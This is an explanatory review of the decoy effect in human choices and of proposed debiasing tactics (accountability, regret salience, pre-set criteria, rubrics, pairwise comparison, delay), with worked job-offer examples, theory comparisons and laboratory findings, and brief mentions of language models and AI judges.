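# Debiasing human and AI choices: the evidence on accountability, criteria set in advance, pairwise comparison and delay

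## The decoy effect and the tactics proposed against it

A choice bias is a systematic shift in what someone chooses, caused by something irrelevant to how good the options are. The decoy effect, also called the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect, is among the most studied. It occurs when adding an inferior option to a list shifts choices towards one of the two better options already there, even though almost nobody picks the new one. Psychologists and marketing researchers have produced it with beers, apartments, job offers and job candidates, but they dispute how common it is outside the laboratory. More recently, researchers have looked for it in language models, the AI systems that generate text.

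The usual advice for reducing biases of this kind is to hold decision-makers accountable, set criteria in advance, score every option on the same sheet, compare options two at a time, or delay the decision. A procedure that reduces one bias can have no effect on another, or make it worse, so these procedures need to be tested against the decoy effect specifically.

### A choice between three jobs

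Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, asked 62 business students to imagine that a long search had left them with three job offers. The offers differed only in how interesting the work was and how good the chances of promotion were. The students were asked to treat the scores as their own ratings. Everyone saw Job 1, Job 2 and one of two versions of Job 3.

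| Option | Work interest (0–100) | Promotion (0–50) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 83 | 34 | Competitor beside Job 3(a), target beside Job 3(b) |
| Job 2 | 74 | 43 | Target beside Job 3(a), competitor beside Job 3(b) |
| Job 3(a) | 71 | 43 | Decoy for Job 2 |
| Job 3(b) | 80 | 34 | Decoy for Job 1 |

Job 3(a) offers the same promotion prospects as Job 2 and slightly duller work, so Job 2 dominates it, meaning that Job 2 is at least as good on every count and better on one. Job 1 does not dominate Job 3(a), because Job 1 has worse promotion prospects. In the list with Job 3(a), that job is therefore the decoy, Job 2 is the target and Job 1 is the competitor. In the list with Job 3(b), the new job is again the decoy, but Job 1 is the target and Job 2 is the competitor. Of the 23 students who got no further instructions, 20 chose whichever job was the target, and none chose the decoy.

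A decoy effect breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot make an existing option more likely to be chosen. In symbols, if *x* belongs to a set *A*, and *A* is part of a larger set *B*, then Pr(*x*; *A*) ≥ Pr(*x*; *B*). Sometimes a decoy drives people away from the target and towards the competitor. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) notes that this "repulsion effect" breaks regularity too.

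The shift is an error because Job 3(a) has no bearing on whether nine more points of interest make up for nine fewer of promotion, which is the choice between Jobs 1 and 2. A student who would take Job 1 when the list includes one version of Job 3, and Job 2 when it includes the other, has not learned anything new about Job 1 or Job 2, and whoever draws up the list can steer the result.

The argument fails if the extra option carries information. A shopper may reasonably infer something about normal prices from a third product on the shelf, or guess that everything on display sells well. Some people also follow rules that refer to the whole menu, such as never ordering the most expensive dish, so adding an even more expensive dish lets them order the one they had ruled out. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*,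 point to several accounts on which context effects are rational. These accounts hardly apply to the job example, since the scores are the chooser's own and there is nothing else to find out.

### The first demonstration

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices between options with two attributes each, in six product classes: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. In one problem, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70, and a third cost $3.00 and also had a rating of 70. Only the $2.60 beer dominates the third, so it is the target.

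The decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with groups that saw no decoy. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and each rise violated regularity. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets, but each group that saw a decoy had only 33 to 40 students, so the figure for any one product is rough.

Huber and colleagues also had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later without the decoys. The effect was much weaker, with the target getting 56% of choices when the decoy was present and 53% when it was absent. They attributed the weaker effect to students repeating their earlier answers. Students picked the decoy only about 2% of the time, so nearly all the movement was between the target and the competitor.

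The target gained 13 points when the decoy was worse only on the target's weaker attribute, but 4 points when it was worse only on the target's stronger one. In the job example, both decoys fall short on interest, which is Job 2's weakness and Job 1's strength, so Job 3(a), the decoy for Job 2, is more potent than Job 3(b), the decoy for Job 1. In later studies, Castillo used a more refined design and replicated the effect, but found it smaller than earlier reports had. Hasan and colleagues, with 2,293 participants, found it robust overall but dependent on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs.

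### Two ways of measuring it

Huber and colleagues compared people's choices between two options with their choices when a decoy was added as a third. This tests regularity directly because it shows what people choose without the decoy. But adding the decoy also lengthens the list, so the comparison can't separate the decoy's effect from any effect of having three options to read. If the same people answer both versions, their memory of the first also affects their answers to the second.

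The alternative is to give everyone three options and vary which one the decoy favours, as Connolly and colleagues did. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) defines an attraction effect as people choosing each of two options more often when the decoy favours it than when the decoy favours the other. A popular job raises the share choosing the target (the option the decoy favours) on one list and lowers it on the other, so without a decoy effect the average is 50%.

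Without a two-option list as a baseline, this design cannot show whether both decoys worked or only one. This can matter because a meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee (1995), *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found violations of regularity only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, avoided the problem in one experiment by running all three lists. About 1,500 people chose between photographs of a big and a small bottle of olive oil. Both decoys worked: adding a big bottle that looked half empty raised the original big bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and adding the matching small decoy raised the original small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. In their later experiments with attributes of this kind, they left out the two-option list, as is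 now common practice.

An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. Hasan and colleagues describe a reanalysis of an experiment in which people judged the size of rectangles. The overall result was a small attraction effect, but results varied with the left-to-right order of the options. Three of the six orders gave a strong attraction effect, two gave a strong repulsion effect, and one gave little or no effect.

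Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) explain in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* how two lists with opposite decoys can test regularity even without a baseline. If regularity holds, each job's share beside its own decoy (its target share) cannot exceed its share in a straight choice between the two jobs. The shares in the straight choice add up to 100%, so the two target shares can average at most 50%. A higher average violates regularity.

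The calculation has to include the people who chose the decoy. Many studies leave them out and report the target's relative share, meaning its share of target and competitor choices only. Suppose that on each list 48 people in 100 choose the target, 42 the competitor and 10 the decoy. The target's relative share is 53%, which looks like a decoy effect, but its absolute share, out of all choices, is 48%, which gives no evidence that the decoy broke regularity. When Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with the absolute measure, the evidence for an attraction effect disappeared in one of them.

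### What each tactic asks of the decider

Choosing a job involves deciding what matters, looking at the offers, comparing them, picking one and perhaps explaining the choice to someone. The tactics apply at different points in this process.

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else. It can be for the process, where the audience judges how someone decided, or for the outcome, where it judges how the decision turned out. In their second experiment, Connolly and colleagues told some students that they would write an essay about how they had decided, that a graduate student would read and evaluate it, and that some of them would be interviewed. The tactic leaves the jobs unchanged and relies on people thinking ahead to the explanation while they compare them. Regret salience, a related prompt that involves no audience, reminds people that they may end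 up disliking the job they pick and wishing they had taken another.

Pre-commitment to criteria moves the first step earlier. Before seeing any offer, the job seeker states what will count and how much, such as that a point of interest is worth the same as a point of promotion. The decoy therefore cannot affect these weights. But the statement has to be specific enough to settle the choice. Someone who writes down only that interest and promotion both matter has not settled the trade-off between Jobs 1 and 2, which is what the decoy influences.

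With structured criteria, the decider scores every option on the same fixed list of attributes, which people who grade essays or AI output call a rubric. This changes how the decider evaluates each option. It is easy to confuse with pre-commitment because a good rubric is usually written before the options arrive, but it can also be written afterwards, and it may list attributes without giving them weights. The table of jobs already contains scores on fixed attributes, and students reading it still favoured the target, so any benefit from structured criteria must come from the act of scoring or from a rule for combining the scores. The decider can score pointwise, marking each option without seeing the others.

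In pairwise comparison, the job seeker considers two jobs at a time instead of all three at once. They compare Job 1 with Job 2, Job 1 with Job 3, and Job 2 with Job 3, naming the better one each time. The tactic must also include a rule for turning the three verdicts into one choice. Developers commonly use pairwise comparison and rubrics with AI judges, which are language models that grade or rank answers, often those of other models.

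The last tactic, deliberate delay, is a required wait or a longer period of thought before the choice becomes final. It gives people more time but doesn't prescribe how they use it. They may spend an extra day working out the trade-off between interest and promotion, or rehearsing the reasons for a first impression. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a larger reasoning budget, which lets it generate more reasoning text before it answers.

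Organisations tend to use several of these tactics together. A hiring panel may agree in advance how to weight its criteria, fill in a scoring sheet and then defend its choice to a manager. If the panel chooses well, nobody can tell from the result which of the three procedures helped.

### What would count as success

If a tactic works, the bias should be smaller among people who used it than among similar people who did not, on the same lists and the same measure.

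Eliminating the decoy effect is not enough to make a tactic successful. Tossing a coin between Jobs 1 and 2 would eliminate it, and so would any instruction that tired or confused people into answering at random, because both bring the target's share to 50%. A successful tactic must also not make decisions worse. Where a task has a right answer, researchers can check accuracy. In matters of taste they have less evidence, but they can check whether people still reject the decoy and whether their choices fit their stated priorities.

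A tactic should also not replace one bias with another. People who have learned to distrust the option that "wins" too easily may start avoiding it, which turns attraction into repulsion. People who compare options in pairs may come to favour whichever appears first. Measuring only the target's share would reveal a large overcorrection, but if the options appear in random order, it would not reveal a preference for the first one.

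The job experiment was too small to show that a reminder about regret eliminated the decoy effect, although Connolly and colleagues concluded that it had. Of the 39 students who read the reminder, 24 (61.5%) chose the target, which was not significantly different from 50% (p = .20). The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 46% to 75%, so the result is compatible with no decoy effect and also with a large one. At least 27 of the 39 students would have had to choose the target for the difference to be significant. If the true share were 62%, a study of this size would fail to detect the effect about three times in four.

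The comparison between groups is sounder. Of the students who saw no reminder, 87% chose the target, compared with 61.5% of those who saw one, a significant difference (p = .04). This suggests that the reminder reduced the decoy effect, but the sample was small and the result doesn't show how much of the effect remained.

To show that a bias has gone, researchers need to say beforehand what size of effect they would consider negligible, and collect enough data to rule out anything bigger. Katsimpokis and colleagues recommend Bayes factors, which express how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike a p value, a Bayes factor can support "no effect". Both methods need large samples. Hasan and colleagues calculated that they needed about 900 choices in each condition to have a 95% chance of detecting a true target share of 58%, after a strict correction for running 24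 tests. Xiao (2021), in *Revisiting the decoy effect*, repeated the job experiment and found a much smaller decoy effect than the original, with insufficient evidence that the reminder about regret reduced it.

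## What theories of the decoy effect predict for each tactic

Researchers still disagree about why decoys work, but most of the debate is about four explanations. A decoy may change how big the gaps between scores look, change how much each attribute counts, give people a reason to pick the target, or bias the series of comparisons through which they build up a preference. A tactic can help only if it acts on the source of the error, so which tactics should work depends on which explanation is right.

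### Stretching the range

A gap of $10 looks large among prices that differ by $20 and small among prices that differ by $600. Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019) built a model of choice on this idea in *A Model of Relative Thinking*. The chooser picks the option with the highest weighted sum of utilities, Σ *w*(Δₖ)·*u*ₖ, where *u*ₖ is the utility from attribute *k* and Δₖ is the attribute's range, the distance between its best and worst values on the menu. The weight *w* falls as the range grows. The model also assumes that *w*(Δ)·Δ rises with Δ, which keeps people sensitive to the absolute size of a gap as well as to its share of the range.

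When the list has only Jobs 1 and 2, interest scores range from 74 to 83, so Job 2's nine-point deficit spans the whole range. Adding Job 3(a), which scores 71 for interest, widens the range to 12 points. The same deficit is now three quarters of the range and looks smaller. The range of promotion scores stays at nine points, so Job 2's advantage there looks as large as before.

Bushong and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to imagine buying a phone. One group expected a price between $490 and $510 and a visit of 5 to 55 minutes. The other expected $190 to $810 and 15 to 45 minutes. Both groups then learned that the phone cost $500 and the visit had taken 30 minutes. The first group was more willing to fill in a 15-minute survey to save $5. A rival theory, the focusing model of Kőszegi and Szeidl, assumes the opposite, that a wide range attracts attention and so makes the attribute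 count for more. If so, Job 3(a) would push people towards Job 1. Somerville (2022) ran an experiment for which the two models make different predictions, and found that people bought more when a price increase widened the range of prices, as relative thinking predicts.

The range account struggles to explain effects from decoys that don't widen the range of either attribute. Job 3(b), at 80 for interest and 34 for promotion, lies within the ranges that Jobs 1 and 2 already span, so it should have no effect. Yet among the students Connolly and colleagues gave no further instructions, 8 of the 10 who saw Job 3(b) chose its target, Job 1. The account could still be right if most students preferred Job 1 anyway and only Job 3(a) had an effect, which the study can't rule out because it had no list with only Jobs 1 and 2. *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect* describes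 a more direct test, in which an additional decoy was placed inside the existing range. A pure range account predicts no change in the relative shares, but the target's share fell significantly.

### Why fixed weights need fixed scales

Suppose a job seeker decides in advance to weight interest at 0.55 and promotion at 0.45, and to apply these weights to the raw points. Job 1 scores 0.55 × 83 + 0.45 × 34 = 60.95, and Job 2 scores 60.05. Adding the decoy, Job 3(a), changes neither total, because no job's score depends on any other job. Whatever the weights, a weighted sum on fixed scales ranks Jobs 1 and 2 the same way with or without the decoy.

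Suppose the job seeker fixes only the weights, and rescales each attribute so that the lowest value on the menu becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This rescaling is common in scoring spreadsheets, and is also the limiting case of Bushong and colleagues' model, in which only a gap's share of the range matters. Without the decoy, Job 1 gets 1 for interest and 0 for promotion, and Job 2 gets the reverse. Adding the decoy raises Job 2's interest score from 0 to (74 − 71) ÷ (83 − 71) = 0.25.

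| Method, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scales, without the decoy | 60.95 | 60.05 | – |
| Fixed scales, with the decoy | 60.95 | 60.05 | 58.40 |
| Scales set by the menu, without the decoy | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| Scales set by the menu, with the decoy | 0.55 | 0.5875 | 0.45 |

The job seeker kept to the announced weights, and the decoy still reversed the result. Dividing by a wider range has the same effect as lowering the weight on interest. If *w* is the weight on interest, Job 2 wins without the decoy when *w* is below 0.5, and with the decoy when *w* is below 4/7 (about 0.57). So the decoy changes the choice only for people whose weight is between those two values.

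Pre-commitment therefore has to cover the scales as well as the weights. The choice of scale matters even without a decoy. If the job seeker expresses each score as a fraction of its maximum (100 for interest and 50 for promotion), the same weights, with interest at 55%, put Job 2 ahead by 0.794 to 0.7625.

Printing the scale beside the scores may not be enough either. The students in the job experiment knew that interest ran from 0 to 100, and Bushong and colleagues cite experiments by Mellers and Cooke that found range effects even with percentage scores, which have natural limits. The range account predicts that a chooser can avoid the decoy effect by calculating with the fixed scale or by judging each job without seeing the others. Comparing Jobs 1 and 2 on their own should also work, because the decoy then cannot widen the range of scores.

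This account gives little reason to expect accountability or delay to reduce the decoy effect. Soltani et al. (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, suggest that range effects could follow from biophysical limits on how the brain represents value. If they are right, trying harder or waiting a day will not restore the scale the brain used before the decoy was added.

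### Shifting the weights

In a second family of theories, the decoy changes how much each attribute matters to the chooser but leaves the scores unchanged. In the simplest version, the chooser gives more weight to the attribute on which the target is strong. Jobs 1 and 2 tie at 117 points each if points on every attribute count equally, so any extra weight on promotion leads the chooser to pick Job 2.

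Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, proposed a more elaborate version in which people look for dominance because it simplifies the task. *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks* describes the steps. When two options are alike on one attribute, their difference on the other stands out, and that attribute gains weight. People then compare the options on that attribute, paying most attention to the two that are close together. Jobs 2 and 3(a) tie on promotion, so interest gains weight, and that alone would favour Job 1. The theory predicts that people choose Job 2 only because of the last step, in which they focus on Jobs 2 and 3(a) and see that Job 2 is better.

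If shifting weights fully explain the decoy effect, committing to weights in advance should eliminate it, even when the scales used to score each attribute depend on the options offered. The range account predicts that it will not, so an experiment that fixed the weights but not the scales could distinguish the two accounts. Scoring the jobs on a list of attributes without agreed weights should not change the effect, because the weights can still shift when the chooser combines the scores. The weight-shift theory has no clear implication for accountability or delay. The evidence for it is also weak. Connolly and colleagues cite a study by Pettibone and Wedell that found little evidence for weight changes and considerable evidence against them.

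### Dominance as a reason

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, suggested that the decoy makes the target easier to justify. Someone who cannot decide whether nine points of interest are worth nine points of promotion looks for another basis for choosing. Job 2 is the only job that clearly beats another, Job 3(a), which gives them a reason, though not a good one, to take it over Job 1.

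*Partially Dominant Choice* (Gerasimou, 2015) states a simple version as a rule that the chooser picks an option that is not worse than any other on the menu and is better than at least one of them. If the chooser cannot rank Jobs 1 and 2, neither is better than another option until Job 3(a) is added, and then only Job 2 is. If the chooser can rank every pair of options, the rule is the same as ordinary rational choice and the decoy has no influence.

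Pre-commitment should therefore work to the extent that it settles the trade-off. A job seeker who commits to treating a point of interest and a point of promotion as equal has fixed both weights and scales, but Jobs 1 and 2 then tie at 117, so one job's dominance over the decoy can still break the tie. Commitments should protect people best when the options' totals are far apart. A scoring sheet without a rule for combining the scores should not help at all, since the dominance is still easy to see.

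This is the only one of the four accounts with a definite prediction for accountability, which is that expecting an audience should preserve or strengthen the decoy effect. Connolly and colleagues argued that people hold a justification to different standards depending on who will hear it. An audience may accept the dominance argument, "at least it beat one of the others". People who imagine regretting the job judge their own reasons more critically, so regret salience should weaken the effect. In *Regret aversion in reason-based choice*, Connolly and Reb add that a regret prompt should weaken an effect if people, on reflection, consider the reason behind it unreasonable. By the same logic, expecting an audience known to reject the dominance argument might reduce the decoy effect, although the theory's proponents have not claimed this.

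Delay could weaken or strengthen the decoy effect. A person might use the time to find a better argument, or might become more attached to the first one.

Justification cannot be the only cause of decoy effects. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* lists reports of biases from irrelevant options in monkeys, amphibians, invertebrates and single-celled organisms, none of which have to justify their choices. Justification may still be an additional source of bias in people.

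### Adding up pairwise comparisons

In the fourth account, people compare options two at a time rather than evaluating the whole menu, and a preference accumulates from the results. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* notes that most prominent models of this kind assume comparisons in pairs, and that eye-tracking studies support this, with people often looking at one attribute at a time. In *A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm*, Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan favour a version in which the chooser counts how many comparisons each option wins. They tested it by blocking particular comparisons.

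Suppose someone is evenly split between Jobs 1 and 2, and also between Jobs 1 and 3(a), because both comparisons involve a difficult trade-off. But they always prefer Job 2 to Job 3(a).

| Comparison | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 against Job 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Job 1 against Job 3(a) | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Job 2 against Job 3(a) | – | 1 | 0 |
| Expected wins | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

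Job 2 is chosen more often than Job 1 even though the chooser has no preference between them. If the chooser picks the job with the most wins, and the results of the three comparisons are independent, Job 2 wins both of its comparisons and is chosen half the time. Job 1 wins both of its comparisons in another quarter of cases. In the remaining quarter, each job wins once. If the chooser then picks at random, the overall shares are 58% for Job 2, 33% for Job 1 and 8% for the decoy. Job 2's share was 50% without the decoy, so adding the decoy raised it, which violates regularity.

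Pairwise comparison can therefore reproduce the bias it is meant to remove, if the chooser counts wins over Job 3(a) in Job 2's favour. Jobs 1 and 2 are still evenly matched, and a chooser who discards the dominated Job 3(a) and then compares only those two will not be swayed by the decoy.

A knockout can also favor Job 2, depending on the order of the comparisons. If Job 2 is compared with the decoy first, it always wins and then has an even chance against Job 1, so it is chosen half the time. If Job 1 is compared with the decoy first, it loses half the time, and Job 2 then beats the decoy. Job 2 also wins half of the remaining cases, which raises its share to 75%.

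The size of the distortion depends on how reliably Job 1 beats the decoy. If Job 1 beats it with probability *q*, Job 2's expected lead is 1 − *q* wins, which falls to zero when *q* is 1. Rath and colleagues use this to explain why decoys often fail when people judge the size of shapes. In their account, the competitor is visibly bigger than the decoy, so it also beats the decoy, as the target does. Fixed weights and scales should help for a similar reason, because they make a vague comparison between Job 1 and the decoy clear. If all points count equally, Job 1 scores 117 and the decoy scores 114.

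Uneven attention increases the target's advantage. As Brendl and colleagues point out, many explanations assume that people compare the target with the decoy because the two look alike. If six of ten comparisons are between Job 2 and Job 3(a) and each other pair gets two, Job 2 would win seven on average and Job 1 would win two. Giving every pair equal time would reduce that ratio to three to two, which still favors Job 2.

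More time should increase the bias if people spend it repeating the comparisons. If they judge each comparison afresh every round, with the probabilities in the table, Job 2 leads Job 1 in half of cases after one full round and in about 90% after ten.

Counting wins within attributes causes the same problem. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, show that crediting options by their rank on each attribute can produce a decoy effect even when the attributes and the attention paid to them stay fixed. For example, suppose each job gets one point for every rival it beats on an attribute and half a point for a tie, with the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Without the decoy, Job 1 leads Job 2 by 0.55 to 0.45. With Job 3(a) added, Job 2 leads Job 1 by 1.225 to 1.10. The same reversal can happen when a panel ranks candidates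 on each criterion instead of scoring them against a fixed standard.

### Hard comparisons and overlooked options

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, treat the decoy as information for a chooser who is unsure what each option is worth. In their model, two options are easier to compare when the difference in their total value is larger relative to the sum of their differences on each attribute. If all points count equally, this ratio is 0 for Jobs 1 and 2, which have the same total. It is 3/21, or 1/7, for Job 1 and Job 3(a), and 3/3, the maximum, for Job 2 and Job 3(a). The chooser therefore learns with certainty, or close to it, that Job 2 is better than Job 3(a) but learns little about Job 1, so it is sensible to lean towards Job 2.

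Shubatt and Yang's model also explains decoys that some rival theories cannot. They point out that relative thinking can explain an ordinary decoy but not one that lies within the existing ranges and merely makes the target look like a good deal. Landry and Webb (2017) propose in *Pairwise Normalization* that the brain scales each attribute value against one rival at a time. Their theory explains both kinds of decoy, but it also predicts that an option worse than both jobs on every attribute can shift the choice between them, whereas Shubatt and Yang's model predicts no shift if that option is equally far from both.

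The remedy for someone with this difficulty is to make Jobs 1 and 2 easier to compare. Giving each job a single total score, using fixed weights and scales, does this by replacing two conflicting differences with one. Delay might also help if extra thought made the comparison easier, but the model makes no prediction about time because it takes the difficulty of each comparison as given.

Li, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, argue that the decoy effect starts earlier, with which options people consider at all. Noticing the decoy reminds people of the similar target, but they may overlook the competitor. This explanation is more plausible for choosing from a long shelf of products than from a table of three jobs. Where it applies, any procedure that makes people look at every option should remove the effect, including a plain scoring sheet, which the other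 theories give no reason to recommend.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts also differ on what happens when the decoy gets worse. If the decoy works by stretching the range, a lower interest score for Job 3(a) would make Job 2's deficit look even smaller. The score should make no difference if people choose Job 2 because it dominates the decoy, since it does so either way. Bushong and colleagues report that Huber and Puto (1983) and Wedell (1991) found choices insensitive to the decoy's distance, while a later meta-analysis and experiments by Soltani et al. found stronger effects from more distant decoys. More than one mechanism may be at work, and the mix may vary with the task.

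Results for the tactics can also help distinguish the accounts. *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) found that showing people the attribute levels before the menu appeared weakened the decoy effect. Most of the accounts predict some benefit from this, so the result does little to separate them. Accountability, delay and weights without scales are more useful for telling them apart.

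The table gives the predicted change in the decoy effect if people carry out each tactic as instructed. The rows on pairwise comparison assume that the chooser sees and thinks about only two jobs at a time. "No change" includes cases where a theory gives no reason to expect a change.

| Tactic | Range | Weight shift | Reason-based | Sequential comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability to an audience | No change | No change | No change or larger | No change |
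| Regret salience | No change | No change | Smaller | No change |
| Weights fixed in advance, scales set by the menu | No change | Gone | Smaller | Smaller |
| Weights and scales fixed in advance, highest total wins | Gone | Gone | Gone unless totals tie | Gone unless totals tie |
| Scores on each attribute, with no rule for combining them | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| One overall mark per option, given without seeing the others | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
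| Pairwise comparison, most wins | Gone | Gone | No change or larger | No change |
| Pairwise comparison, decided by target against competitor | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Deliberate delay | No change | No change | Smaller or larger | Larger |

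## Laboratory experiments on accountability

Three research teams have compared the decoy effect in people who expected to justify their choice with the effect in people who did not. None found that accountability reduced the effect, and two found that it made the effect stronger. One team also tested making the possibility of regret salient, which reduced the effect, though the evidence that this eliminated the effect is weaker.

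### Choices that classmates would see

Simonson ran the earliest test, reported in *Choice Based on Reasons*. In a pilot with 147 marketing students, the decoy effect was significantly stronger among those who expected the class to evaluate their choices. In the main study, Simonson randomly assigned 372 students at three universities to a confidential or an accountable group. The confidential group left their names off the questionnaire, while the accountable group printed their names and initialled each page. Simonson told the accountable group that a booklet would list everyone's choices by surname, that the class would evaluate them, and that they might have to justify their decisions.

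Some students in each group saw only two options, some also saw a decoy for the first option, and some also saw a decoy for the second. The study therefore has the two-option baseline that many later experiments lack. The table gives each option's share of choices.

| Option | Group | No decoy | With its own decoy | With its rival's decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper beer | Confidential | 36% | 42% | 26% |
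| Cheaper beer | Accountable | 27% | 44% | 11% |
| Better-quality beer | Confidential | 64% | 67% | 57% |
| Better-quality beer | Accountable | 73% | 87% | 53% |
| Smoother car | Confidential | 33% | 59% | 29% |
| Smoother car | Accountable | 44% | 65% | 17% |
| More economical car | Confidential | 67% | 69% | 31% |
| More economical car | Accountable | 56% | 83% | 34% |

Adding a decoy for an option raised that option's share by an average of 9 percentage points in the confidential group and 20 in the accountable group. All eight changes violate regularity. The decoys raised shares even though Simonson had printed the range of each attribute across all brands on the market beside the attribute's name.

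Simonson also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for how important each student had said the attributes were. Dominating a decoy multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 3.2 in the confidential group and 5.0 in the accountable group. The multiplier was 1.55 times as large in the accountable group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 2.25, so it is fairly clear that the decoy had a stronger effect in that group, but not how much stronger. The interval may be too narrow because the model treats a student's choices of beer and car as independent.

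The accountability manipulation was mild. Accountable students rated the likelihood of having to justify their choices at 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.2 in the confidential group, and the difference was only marginally significant at two of the three universities. The effect might have been larger if students had been more convinced that they would have to justify their choices.

Accountability did not strengthen every context effect. Simonson also tested the compromise effect, in which an option gains share when it becomes the middle one. This effect was equally strong in the accountable and confidential groups, although accountability had strengthened it too in the pilot.

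The audience also influenced which products people chose. When the list included a decoy for the better-quality beer, that beer did 20 points better among accountable students than among those whose choices were confidential. The cheaper beer, with its own decoy, did only 2 points better. Simonson suggests that students expected classmates to approve of the better beer. Accountable people may therefore be guessing what their audience likes as well as looking for reasons to give.

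### Hiring decisions, alone and in groups

Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006), in *Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions*, tested both process and outcome accountability. Participants played managers choosing a salesperson for a retailer, either alone or in groups. They knew that the case was real and that the researchers had records of how each candidate later performed.

The decoy effect appeared overall for both individuals and groups, so discussing the choice with colleagues did not remove it. But it appeared only when the deciders knew they would have to justify their decision process, a form of accountability that many researchers have recommended over outcome accountability as a remedy for bias.

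The result may mean that process accountability strengthened a decoy effect that was otherwise too weak to detect in this task. This reading fits the other experiments better than the literal one, that a decoy has no effect on people who don't expect to be asked how they decided, which conflicts with the clear effect in Simonson's confidential group.

### Regret and accountability side by side

In the job experiment described earlier, Connolly and colleagues tested the effect of prompting people to think about regret, without any audience. The target was chosen by 20 of the 23 controls, compared with 24 of the 39 students who had read a warning about regret.

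Comparing the two lists shows how much the decoy influenced choices. Among controls, Job 2 got 12 of 13 choices when listed with its own decoy but 2 of 10 when listed with Job 1's decoy, a difference of 72 percentage points. Among students who had read the warning, it got 15 of 22 and 8 of 17, a difference of 21 points.

Afterwards the students imagined that each job had turned out badly, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they would regret taking it. Controls expected to regret the target job less than the competitor (3.87 against 5.00). Students who had read the warning expected to regret the two jobs about equally (4.36 and 4.31).

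The second experiment had 242 business students in three groups: control, regret salience and accountability. Students in the accountability group expected the essay and possible interview described earlier. About half of each group chose a job for themselves based on flexible hours and location. The others played consultants choosing a plant manager based on interview and work-sample ratings. Both tasks used the same scores. One option scored 5 on the first attribute and 80 on the second, its rival scored 7 and 66, and the decoys scored 4 and 80 or 7 and 54.

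One of the two main options was more popular in every group, so the table separates the lists by which option the decoy favoured. It shows how many students chose that option, the target.

| Task and list | Control | Regret salience | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, decoy favours the less popular option | 12 of 21 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Job, decoy favours the more popular option | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
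| Candidate, decoy favours the less popular option | 9 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 13 of 20 |
| Candidate, decoy favours the more popular option | 18 of 20 | 12 of 19 | 20 of 20 |
| All lists | 56 of 82 (68%) | 33 of 80 (41%) | 61 of 80 (76%) |

Nobody chose a decoy. The regret prompt cut the target's share by 27 points compared with the control group (p = .001).

Accountability raised the target's share by 8 points, which was not significant (p = .30). The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 22. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from accountability, but it leaves open whether accountability did harm or had no effect. When the decoy favoured the more popular option, all 40 accountable students chose the target, so that share could not have risen further.

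Connolly and colleagues had expected accountability to matter more in the hiring task, as in the experiment by Slaughter and colleagues. The target's share rose from 66% to 83% in the hiring task (p = .13) and stayed at about 70% in the job task. With around 40 people in each group, that pattern could easily be due to chance. Connolly and Reb, summarising the experiment before its publication, called the increase in the hiring task significant, but it is not significant on the published figures.

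Only 49% of the accountable students said afterwards that they had expected to explain their choice. Of those 39 students, 37 (95%) chose the target, compared with 24 of the other 41 (59%) and 68% of the control group. These differences may not be due to accountability. The students who reported expecting an audience may already have differed from the rest, or choosing an option with an obvious argument in its favour may have affected their memory of what they had expected. Connolly and colleagues rely on the comparison of the full groups, which avoids this problem.

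### Did regret salience eliminate the effect?

Connolly and colleagues use the word "eliminated" for both experiments, but the first experiment's results don't justify it. As explained earlier, a target share of 61.5% among 39 people is compatible with no decoy effect and with a large one. It is also higher than the 58% that Hasan and colleagues later planned their much larger study to detect. The regret prompt looked powerful because the controls' share was 87%, which Connolly and colleagues themselves call unusually large. Compared with the second experiment's 68%, the same regret group would have looked almost unaffected.

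The second experiment is stronger evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the target's share in the regret group runs from about 31% to 52%, which excludes an effect close to the size of the controls'. Pooling the two experiments gives 57 target choices out of 119 (48%), with an interval from about 39% to 57%. A small decoy effect could therefore have remained after the prompt, but probably not a large one.

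Neither experiment had a group that saw only the two main options. Even without that baseline, the control results violate regularity, because the target's share averaged well over 50% and nobody chose a decoy. In the regret groups, however, an average near 50% could result from one decoy attracting people to its target and another repelling them.

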